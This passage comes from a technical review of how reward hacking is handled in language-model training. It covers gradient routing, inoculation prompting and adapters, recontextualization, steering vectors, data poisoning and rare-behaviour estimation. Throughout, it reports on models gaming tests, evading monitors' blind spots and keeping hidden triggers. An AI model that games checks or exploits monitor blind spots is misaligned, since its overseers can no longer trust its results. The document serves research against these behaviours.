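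This makes it hard to predict from a small sample whether routing will work. A developer can measure how many cheats the monitor flags during training, but not how many it misses. A falling number of flags could mean that the model is cheating less or that it is shifting to cheats the monitor misses.

### Learning from coding transcripts

In their largest experiment, which was supervised and used Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues labelled a random 20% of the gaming transcripts. The transcripts came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding tasks with exploitable tests.

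After training, the researchers tested the model on 99 new tasks, allowing up to 64 turns for each. A solution counted as correct if it passed the task's tests and a language-model judge did not flag it as gaming. The researchers ran this evaluation with and without a prompt that told the model it was an authorised tester and should look for ways to pass without doing the work. The gaming transcripts in the collection had been generated with the same prompt, but the researchers removed it from the training data.

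The table shows how often models gamed the tasks when given this prompt.

| Training | Gaming with the prompt |
|---|---|
| No further training | about 30% |
| Perfect filtering | about 30% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, no routing | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

When the researchers read the GRAFT model's attempts, they found that it always tried to solve the task honestly.

The result is surprisingly good. Absorption could at best stop the kept adapter from learning anything from the gaming transcripts. Perfect filtering does that too, and it left gaming at about 30%. Something in GRAFT must therefore have made the model less likely to game than it was before training. Comparing the two adapter methods suggests that routing was responsible, but neither absorption nor preempted exploration explains how.

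The change may not be entirely desirable, because the prompt explicitly permitted the model to look for exploits, and a model that refuses to do so is not following its user's instructions. Ward and colleagues make this point and use the test only to measure the model's tendency to game.

Without the prompt, routing had less of an advantage. Every method kept gaming below about 5% except ordinary training and filtering out only the labelled transcripts, which left most of the gaming in the data. Training two adapters without routing also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did.

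The researchers trained only one model with each method, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also made only one attempt at each task with the prompt. Even if the judge made no mistakes, finding no gaming in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Because they chose the labelled transcripts at random, the experiment did not test a blind spot.

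### Lower performance on the honest task

In the reinforcement learning experiments, GRAFT often reduced gaming more than a penalty did but left the model worse at the intended task. This may be because some useful skills develop in the removable adapter and are lost when it is removed.

The loss is greatest when the combined model only cheats, as in the version of the sorting task described earlier. If a monitor caught enough of the cheating, a developer could solve that problem by removing the reward for cheating altogether.

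Countdown-Code did not have this problem. Cheating was possible on every puzzle, but the combined model replaced the test in at most 38% of attempts, so it still produced many honest solutions. The starting model was already fairly good at the puzzles. Routing is likely to be less useful for tasks the model can rarely do honestly, because cheating then leaves the kept adapter almost nothing to learn from.

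### More realistic monitors

All the monitors in Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules that checked for particular words or for a particular change to a test, and their blind spots were equally simple. The researchers did not test language-model judges, whose errors are harder to predict and which developers are more likely to use. They also used only tasks that the model completed in a single response.

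False alarms also need more study. The recall experiment varied how many cheats the monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest work.

A small experiment in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026), another forum post, shows how hard it can be to replace a simple rule. It used Qwen3-4B and the programming loophole from Wong and colleagues' experiments. Much as Wu and Tang did, the author looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated examples of cheating from honest solutions, instead of labelling the model's attempts.

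At first, routing with this direction removed all the gaming, but so did routing with a direction that separated vampires from werewolves. Both worked because the author had inserted ready-made cheats into the early training batches to save time, and almost any meaningful direction could distinguish these cheats from the model's own writing. When the author tested the directions on the model's own attempts, no direction built without labels scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

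The author then gave the two adapters different starting values, so that one would be more inclined to learn cheating, and did not route individual attempts. The model gamed 52.9% of the time with both adapters and 19.5% after the author deleted the one meant for cheating. When the author reversed the starting values, the deployed model still gamed 22% of the time. Each test used only 32 problems, so the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance. Ward and colleagues' model also gamed about 22% of the time after they deleted one of two adapters trained without routing. Much of the reduction in the smaller experiment may likewise have come from splitting the learning between two adapters and deleting one.

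### Combining routing with penalties

A developer can combine penalties with routing. Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors use some to penalise attempts and others to route them. With a single monitor, a developer can route ordinary attempts and penalise only anchor attempts, as in the toy tasks.

Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the risk that the model learns to exploit the monitor against the benefit of more effective learning. This suggests using penalties with monitors that are hard to evade, such as a check for any change to a test file the model has no reason to edit. Routing would be better suited to a language-model judge with unknown blind spots.

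The two methods can also interfere with each other. In the hard-puzzle example, the flagged cheat protects the kept adapter by lowering the advantage of other cheats. If the developer penalises the flagged cheat, the advantage of an unflagged one rises from 0.09 to 0.9. The penalty brings back honest attempts for the model to learn from, but it also pushes the model towards cheats that no monitor catches.

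Restricting the penalty to anchor attempts avoids some of this conflict, because the combined model can still earn its full reward from the flagged cheat. However, the kept adapter could then learn during the anchor attempts to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The toy models did not end up cheating this way when a fifth of their attempts were anchors. Raising that share to improve honest performance would also increase this risk.

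## Prompts, steering vectors and adapters that are removed after training

Gradient routing trains its removable parameters alongside the kept ones. A developer can instead induce the unwanted behaviour during training with a prompt, a steering vector added to the network's activations, or an adapter trained beforehand. The model then shows the behaviour without having to learn it, and the developer removes the prompt, vector or adapter before deployment. These methods don't need a monitor to flag individual examples, but the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it or collect examples of it.

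### Why well-predicted examples teach little

In supervised training, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Training pushes that token's logit up by

1 − p

which is the single-sample rule from the three-action example with an advantage of 1. The other logits move down by the same total amount. Every parameter's gradient is a weighted sum of these pushes, so when they are small, the update usually is too.

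If a training example contains a cheat and the model gives the cheat's first token a probability of 2%, the push towards that token is 0.98, which is one minus the probability. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 90%, the push falls to 0.10. The same answer may also contain ordinary Python that the instruction makes no easier to predict, which the model still learns at the usual rate.

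Reinforcement learning complicates this because the instruction also changes what the model samples. If cheating earns Δ more reward than honest work and the model cheats with probability p, the average push towards cheating is p × (1 − p) × Δ. Raising p from 5% to 50% with an instruction makes this push about five times as large. Raising p from 5% to 99% reduces the push to about a fifth of its original size, but the model then rarely attempts honest work.

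### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed it independently, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such an instruction for reinforcement learning. It describes known exploits, such as ending the program before the tests run, and asks the model to cheat at every opportunity so that the developers can find flaws in their training environments.

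Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a model without prior instruction training, on Python problems whose solutions just returned the answer the visible test expected. They added an instruction to every problem, such as one asking for code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. They tested the model without the instruction, using two hidden tests as well as the visible one. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though every training example was a cheat, probably because it had learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the C# language, were much less effective.

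Every example gets the same instruction, so nobody has to identify the ones that contain cheats. Adding the instruction to data without cheats did not significantly reduce task performance.

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model of how training with the instruction affects behaviour without it:

change without the instruction = carry-over × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

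The level is how much of the behaviour the model shows, and the carry-over is the share of the change that remains after the instruction is removed. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time without the instruction, every training example is a cheat, and the carry-over is 0.8. If the instruction makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, training adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points, so the trained model cheats 21% of the time without the instruction. If the instruction has no effect on the untrained model, training adds 0.8 × 95 = 76 points, and the rate is 81%.

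Inoculation can therefore work in two ways. A strong instruction can leave the model little to learn, or the model can learn the behaviour but show little of it without the instruction, which is a low carry-over. The second is riskier because a similar prompt might bring the cheating back. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was the Qwen2-7B experiment, where no instruction made the model cheat before training. If the formula is right, the protection there came from a low carry-over.

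The same formula applies to behaviour the developer wants. In one test, when the training answers were both playful and brief, an instruction to be brief let the model learn playfulness but hardly any brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning either trait, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Preliminary experiments suggested that protection might weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model starts to interpret the instruction differently.

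### Gaming and its side effects

Much of the evidence for inoculation prompting concerns emergent misalignment rather than gaming itself. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tan and colleagues reduced it in models trained on three datasets, including one of reward-hacking examples, by telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour from each dataset when the prompt was removed after training.

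The best-known practical result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who tested inoculation prompting in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment from gaming by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still learned to game.

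Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating directly, using the Countdown-Code puzzles. Two Qwen models cheated on nearly every puzzle when the prompt contained a hint about the loophole, and on almost none after the researchers removed the hint. They conclude that the models had not deeply internalised the cheating. But a model that had learned to cheat whenever it received such a hint would produce the same results.

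### Recontextualization

Instructing a model to cheat during reinforcement learning can make it cheat throughout the run. Recontextualization, a method by Azarbal and colleagues, avoids this by using different prompts for sampling and training. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The training code then treats those answers as if the model had given them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour.

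Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 60% of the time under the permissive one. If an honest answer has an advantage of 1, training pushes the model toward it with a strength of 0.05 under the discouraging prompt and 0.60 under the permissive one. For a cheat with the same advantage, the push is 0.95 under the discouraging prompt and 0.40 under the permissive one. Training under the permissive prompt therefore makes the model learn more from the honest samples, which are the majority, and less from the few cheats. The aim is a model that stays honest even when its instructions allow cheating.

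Recontextualization needs two suitable prompts but no labels on the answers. It leaves the faulty reward in place, so cheating that the discouraging prompt fails to prevent can still have a higher advantage than honest work. Tan and colleagues cite Azarbal and colleagues as evidence that prompts of this kind can reduce gaming in reinforcement learning.

### Steering vectors and concept ablation

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the network's activations instead of its prompt. During training, the code adds a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then needs to shift less in that direction to fit the data. If fitting the data requires moving the activations 5 units along the direction and the vector supplies 4, the parameters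 have to supply only 1.

The vector comes from comparing the model's activations under opposite prompts. In Riché and colleagues' version, a language model writes 50 questions and five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the behaviour and the other forbidding it. The model being trained answers each question ten times under every prompt, and a judge selects pairs of answers that clearly differ in the behaviour. The vector is the average difference in activations between the paired answers. The developer therefore needs a description of the behaviour and a judge that can recognise it in these answers, but no labels on the training data.

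Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), by Casademunt and colleagues, instead finds directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them during training, so the model has to fit the data without them. The developer restores the directions afterwards. The original method finds candidate directions by comparing activations before and after ordinary training on the same data. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and decides which directions to remove. This requires judging a few directions instead of every training example.

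### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues supply the behaviour with a LoRA adapter:

1. They train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour.
2. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data, which shows both wanted and unwanted behaviour.
3. They delete the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

In most of the experiments, the loss at the start of the second step was lower than in ordinary training, as expected if the frozen adapter already accounts for part of the data.

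Two variants add gates, small trainable functions that adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each token. In the simpler variant, the gates can only weaken the frozen adapter where it is not useful. In the other, called complementary gating, strengthening the frozen adapter also weakens the task adapter. The developer deletes the gates together with the frozen adapter.

The researchers compared these adapters with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and KL regularisation in nine setups, using models from five families. In one setup, the task data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general chat answers that a language model had rewritten to be harmful.

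On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted behaviour most, but it kept less of the wanted behaviour than prompting or steering did. The simpler gated version kept about as much of the wanted behaviour as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted behaviour. The version with complementary gates kept about as much as ordinary training and suppressed about as much as steering. CAFT and KL regularisation did worse overall.

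The size of the adapters' advantage is unclear, because the confidence intervals are wide and results varied widely between setups. The comparison somewhat favoured the other methods, because the researchers reported the best of several versions of prompting and steering in four setups and of KL regularisation in all nine, but did not tune the inoculation adapters in this way. A more important limitation here is that every setup used supervised training and none involved gaming a test or a reward. The closest was one on sycophancy, where a model agrees with users who are wrong.

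Inoculation adapters need examples of the unwanted behaviour, but these can come from a different source than the task data. Adapters trained on answers to the task's own prompts worked no better than adapters trained on unrelated prompts. This would be useful against gaming, because a developer could write cheating solutions to old problems and reuse the adapter when training on other problems. The result doesn't show whether the adapter would cover new kinds of cheating.

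The researchers also tested two controls in place of the inoculation adapter. A random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated behaviour reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour, though it suppressed the unwanted one less than the inoculation adapter did. Riché and colleagues suspect that the model had partly tied what it learned to the presence of the unrelated adapter. Some of the inoculation adapter's benefit might therefore also come from learned behaviour carrying over poorly once the adapter is removed.

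### Behaviour that no prompt can produce

Inoculation prompting is unreliable when the model can't or won't follow the instruction. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases: a cipher the model had not learned, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a model not trained to follow instructions.

The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by seven places in the alphabet, the second by eight, and so on, so that "bonjour" becomes "iwwtzge". The training answers were in French encoded with this cipher, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Telling the model during training to use the cipher did not prevent it from learning the cipher. With each of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during training.

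Prompting also failed to suppress the hate speech, while the adapters succeeded. In the third case, only the adapters reduced sycophancy, though not completely. The researchers first had to train a temporary adapter for following instructions in that case, because the inoculation adapter would otherwise have learned that skill too, and deleting the inoculation adapter would have removed the skill from the final model.

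These results matter for gaming because a model may discover an exploit during training that it could not have carried out when asked at the start. An adapter can supply that exploit only if the developer already knows about it and has examples to train on. A general instruction to cheat might also cover unknown exploits, but only if the model connects them with the instruction. Some evidence suggests that models can make this connection. In an experiment where a secret trigger in the prompt made a model misbehave, Tan and colleagues prevented most of the effect by mentioning "an unusual token", without identifying the trigger or the affected examples.

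### Triggers left behind

A model can learn to misbehave only when its prompt resembles the one used in training. It then looks safe in ordinary tests but misbehaves when a user happens to write something similar.

Dubiński and colleagues found such triggers in several models trained with inoculation prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the prompt described it as a "maximally truth-seeking AI". That description had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

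In another experiment, a model was trained on data that included facts from Hitler's biography in answers with a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in that format. Telling it during training to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing almost eliminated this under ordinary conditions, but repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and after training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona.

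Training a model on its own answers can reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated that instruction on unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the training answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, compared with 21.6% if they came from another model. With GPT-4.1's own answers, harmless instructions and instructions to do the opposite triggered no misaligned answers. Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

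Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning gave 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the drop.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, and often on its reasoning too. This may be one reason inoculation prompting worked well in Anthropic's tests. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the instruction to recorded attempts and trained on them by imitation, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Recontextualization also pairs answers with a prompt that did not produce them, so it might leave similar triggers, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test it.

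Incomplete filtering can also create triggers, because it leaves some bad examples mixed in with ordinary ones. GPT-4o trained on a similar mixture, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

Inoculation adapters should leave fewer triggers than inoculation prompting, because a user cannot reattach a deleted adapter by writing a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the task data. Inoculation prompting left triggers of all these kinds. The plain adapter left none that the researchers could find, and the simpler gated version left a few weak ones. Complementary gates left clear triggers in two setups,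 but these were much weaker than the ones left by prompting.

Because hand-written prompts could easily miss a trigger, Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor in two of the setups. It held 20 conversations with each model and collected the prompts that produced the most harmful answers from any model. These prompts did not make models trained with the plain or simpler gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. The audit did not search for triggers in models trained with complementary gates. The researchers call the result weak evidence, since an auditor can also miss triggers.

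### Fixed in advance or learned during training

An inoculation adapter resembles the removable adapter in GRAFT, but it learns the unwanted behaviour before the main training starts and does not change afterwards. The two-parameter example from the section on partly labelled data, in which the kept k and the removable r had to add up to 1, shows what difference this makes. If the developer fixes r at some value a beforehand instead of training it, training leaves

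k = 1 − a

whatever the share of labelled examples. Fixing r at 0.83 gives k = 0.17, the same result as routing with 80% of the examples labelled. But if the frozen adapter contributes nothing to some new kind of cheat, a is zero for that cheat and k learns all of it.

The frozen adapter also starts protecting the kept parameters at the first training step. With routing, the removable parameters initially encode nothing about the behaviour, so they can't absorb it yet. But they can learn new cheats as the model discovers them, if the monitor flags enough related examples. A frozen adapter can't do this. If it made the model cheat in nearly every attempt, it would also leave few honest attempts to learn from, which can happen with routing too.

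Unlike removable parameters, a frozen adapter can't learn useful skills during training. But if it already has a useful skill, training puts less pressure on the task adapter to learn that skill.

The small forum experiment from the previous section, which gave two adapters different starting values and deleted one, falls between these approaches. The starting values came from the average difference in activations between cheating and honest solutions to the same problems. Deleting the adapter removed about 63% of the gaming, though the starting values may have contributed little to that. The remaining model solved about 17% of the problems honestly. Unlike Riché and colleagues' adapter, the deleted one started training with only a bias towards the behaviour, and no labels guided it afterwards.

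## Gaming that is rare in training

Most remedies need examples of gaming, which either a monitor flags during training or a developer collects beforehand. When gaming is rare, there may be hardly any examples. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at tasks during training and games 1 in every 100,000, and the monitor flags 20% of the cases of gaming on average. Training then contains about ten cases, and the monitor flags about two of them. There is a 14% chance that it flags none.

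### What two flagged examples can do

Two examples are too few to fit a classifier. As a rule of thumb, simple statistical models need about ten examples of the rarer class for every feature they use. Two examples are probably also too few to build features in removable parameters. In the Countdown-Code experiment, by comparison, the monitor initially flagged about 20 of every 1,000 attempts.

If the monitor also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest attempts, it produces about 1,000 false alarms alongside the two real cases. A person could review them all. Without that review, the removable parameters would learn almost entirely from honest work, and the developer would then delete what they had learned.

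Ward and colleagues tested routing only on common gaming. They first fine-tuned their Countdown-Code model on contaminated solutions, partly so that reinforcement learning would discover the cheats more consistently. Even the rarest of the three main cheats began at 0.8% of attempts, 800 times the rate in this example. Their tests with low recall also used common gaming, so any claim about how routing would handle rare gaming is an inference.

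Remedies that limit optimisation are better suited to rare gaming because they need no flagged examples. If a cheat earns 0.5 more reward than honest work, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.5/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is 148. A cheat initially used in 8% of attempts rises to 93%, but one used in 1 in 100,000 rises to only 0.15%. With β at 0.05, the rare cheat reaches 18%, so the penalty still has to be strong enough. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would use the rare cheat at most once in 1,000 attempts. Both remedies limit rare good solutions just as much.

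### How rare gaming escapes notice

If a model games with probability p, the chance of seeing no gaming in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A developer who finds no gaming in n attempts can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about

3 / n

Ruling out a cheating rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 attempts with no cheating detected, assuming the checker recognises every cheat. If the checker catches only 20% of cheats, it takes about 1.5 million. If the checker always misses a certain kind of cheat, no number of attempts can rule that kind out.

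Noticing a new kind of misbehaviour usually takes more than one instance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 responses from real use of OpenAI's models after a release. They assumed they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, which put their detection limit at about 1 in 35,000. Gaming that occurred in 1 in 100,000 responses would appear about seven times in such a sample and could easily be missed.

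The sample must also resemble real use. One kind of gaming is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate later measured was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated setup and the real one.

### Slow growth, then fast

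In reinforcement learning, gaming that starts out rare may not stay rare. Consider a policy with two actions, an honest one and a cheat that earns 0.5 more. If it cheats with probability p, the average push on the cheat's logit is 0.5 × p × (1 − p), and the honest logit gets the opposite push. At a learning rate of 1, the gap between the two logits grows by p × (1 − p) per step. Multiplying by p × (1 − p) again converts this into a change in probability:

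change in p per step ≈ p² × (1 − p)²

While p is small, a cheat that is ten times as common grows a hundred times as fast.

| Rate of cheating | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1% | about 900 |
| 1% to 10% | about 95 |
| 10% to 90% | about 27 |

After 50,000 steps, the cheating rate has only doubled, to 1 in 50,000, so a developer who checked then would have little reason to worry. After another 50,000 steps, the policy cheats most of the time.

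These figures are calculated for an idealised policy that learns from averages. Real training uses samples, so a short run may never produce the cheat. Related behaviours also share parameters in real networks, so a rare cheat could grow faster if training reinforced a similar, more common one. The measured cases of growth started from much higher rates. For example, the unflagged cheat in Countdown-Code rose from 1.6% to about 26% under a penalty.

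OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case from a real product. While training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and the habit became obvious over several generations of models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so "goblin" was nearly 80 times as common in its responses as in others. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. The case shows that a small quirk rewarded in one setting can spread to others, though the published figures do not trace the habit's growth from the start.

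If the monitor misses cheats at random, it also produces more labels as a cheat becomes more common. Once the cheat appears in 1% of attempts, a monitor with 20% recall flags about two in every 1,000 attempts, and the removable parameters can begin to learn from them. Routing might then work much as it does for common gaming, except that the kept parameters have already learned something from the earlier, unflagged cheats. If the monitor has a blind spot for the cheat, it produces no labels even as the cheat becomes more common.

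### One cheat in a group of sixteen

GRPO and similar algorithms give a single rare cheat more weight because they divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward and the other, a cheat, earns g more.

1. The group's mean is g/16 above the common reward, so the cheat is 15g/16 above the mean and each other attempt is g/16 below it.
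2. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean: ((15g/16)² + 15 × (g/16)²) / 16 = 15g²/256.
3. The standard deviation is the square root of that, or √15 × g/16.
4. The cheat's advantage is 15g/16 divided by √15 × g/16, which is √15, or about 3.9.

The gain g cancels out, so a cheat that earns slightly more than the other attempts gets the same advantage as one that earns far more. (Code that divides by 15 instead of 16 when computing the variance gives an advantage of 3.75.) If eight of the 16 attempts were cheats, each cheat would have an advantage of only 1.

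This matters most on problems that the model always fails unless it cheats. If eight honest attempts succeed and get the same reward as the cheat, the cheat's advantage falls to about 0.9.

The same cancellation weakens reward penalties. When a group contains one cheat and all the other attempts earn the same reward, the cheat's advantage is +3.9 if the monitor misses it and −3.9 if the monitor catches it, for any penalty larger than the gain. With a recall of 20%, the average is 0.8 × 3.9 − 0.2 × 3.9, or about +2.3, so training reinforces the cheat however large the penalty is. The monitor would have to catch more than half of the cheats to make the average negative. The earlier rule that a bigger penalty can make up for random misses assumed that nothing rescales the rewards. On problems that the model solves about half the time, a very large penalty could barely make the average negative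 at 20% recall. These conclusions follow from the formula, but gaming was too common in the penalty experiments described earlier to test them.

Under GRAFT, a lone cheat that the monitor flags updates only the removable adapter, with an advantage of about 4.1 because the baseline leaves it out. At 20% recall, though, the monitor misses four out of five rare cheats, and those update both adapters with an advantage of 3.9.

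### A few hundred missed documents

Rare gaming cannot become more common in the data during supervised training, so whether it matters depends on how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured that number for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

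Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, aiming to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

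Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is bad and a filter catches 98% of the bad ones. It misses 200 in a dataset of 100 million documents and 2,000 in a dataset of a billion. If a few hundred are enough to affect a model whatever the size of the dataset, the filter for the larger dataset has to catch 99.8% to keep the number missed at 200.

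It is uncertain how well this carries over from planted triggers to missed gaming. The poisoned documents taught one simple response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else, so the clean data did not contradict it. Missed cheats would vary more and compete with honest solutions to similar problems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive later stages of training, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Still, the roughly 190 cheats in the Countdown-Code data were enough to start one model towards near-constant cheating.

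### Estimating rates that are too low to sample

Researchers have several ways to estimate how often a model does something without waiting for it to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from prompts that have not yet produced the behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a request still gives a particular harmful answer some small probability. They calculate this probability from the network's outputs for a modest set of prompts and take the ten highest values. If each probability P is converted to −log(−log P), the highest value expected among n prompts rises roughly linearly with log n, and they extend that line to larger n.

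Forecasts about misuse based on 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the small set, since each forecast extends a line fitted to ten points.

Importance sampling makes the behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. If an altered model cheats in 10% of attempts, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those cheats, the original's rate is 1 in 100,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies this by choosing prompts that are more likely to produce the behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights instead, and tests this on events as rare as one in a billion in models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters. *Weighted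 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and shifts sampling towards the most informative partly written answers.

A small probability can also be estimated as a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model passes a series of increasingly severe thresholds, each time starting from the cases that passed the previous one. Five stages with a 10% pass rate each give a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method requires a score that rises gradually, such as the length of an answer, but rewriting a test is usually all or nothing. Their prompts are also artificial, so they present the results as a way to compare models rather than as rates in real use.

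All these methods can detect gaming only if the developer can recognise the cheat, so they can show how rare a known exploit is but cannot reveal an unknown one. They also measure a model at one moment, and in reinforcement learning the rate of gaming may soon change.

### Making more examples

If real examples of cheating are too rare to train a monitor or removable parameters, a developer can produce artificial ones. The simplest way is to ask a model to cheat, or steer it towards cheating, and collect the results. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such samples resemble spontaneous ones. They drew a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to collect spontaneous examples of behaviours such as swearing and switching to Chinese. The behaviours in their main tests occurred at rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

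Prompts and steering vectors produced more examples with little compute, but these differed greatly from the genuine ones. For example, when the model swore unprompted while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", it worked the swear word into a definition, but under steering it wrote something close to gibberish. Fine-tuning on genuine examples eventually gave a better match, but it took about a million model runs to catch up with prompts and steering, mostly to find the examples. No method produced faithful examples with little compute. None of the behaviours was gaming, but Xun and colleagues chose easy cases and expect methods that fail on them to do poorly on harder ones.

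Another option is to build environments where cheating is frequent and easy to detect, such as ImpossibleBench. Models may recognise these as artificial. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified 98.9–100% of runs from purpose-built tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model might cheat differently in such an environment, and a monitor trained there might detect the test format instead of the cheating. Wong and colleagues' probe and the directions in the forum experiment both did better on cheats collected beforehand than on those that models produced during training. The artificial format may matter less when the target is another training environment, since many of those also look like tests.

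The mismatch might matter less for removable parameters, if what they learn carries over. Ward and colleagues tested their Countdown-Code model on LeetCode problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, it gamed in 39.6% of attempts on average, up from 11.5% before reinforcement learning, though the rate varied widely between runs. It mostly copied the expected answers from the visible test into its program, which was impossible in Countdown-Code. Deleting the removable adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. They also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the original, and in four of them the model gamed about as often as before training.

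A developer could use this by training the removable parameters on frequent, easily detected cheats before or alongside the real tasks, so that they already contain relevant features when a rare cheat first appears. This is more plausible because Riché and colleagues' adapters worked when trained on unrelated prompts. But Ward and colleagues did not continue training on the LeetCode problems, so their result does not show whether the removable adapter would have kept the other parameters from learning the new cheat.

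## Testing whether the gaming is gone

When training ends, a developer has to decide which model to deploy, often using only the proxy reward and the share of attempts that the monitor flags. Both can look good even if the model games constantly. Neither routing gradients nor changing the objective solves this problem, since neither measures how much gaming the monitor has missed.

### Choosing a model by what the developer can see

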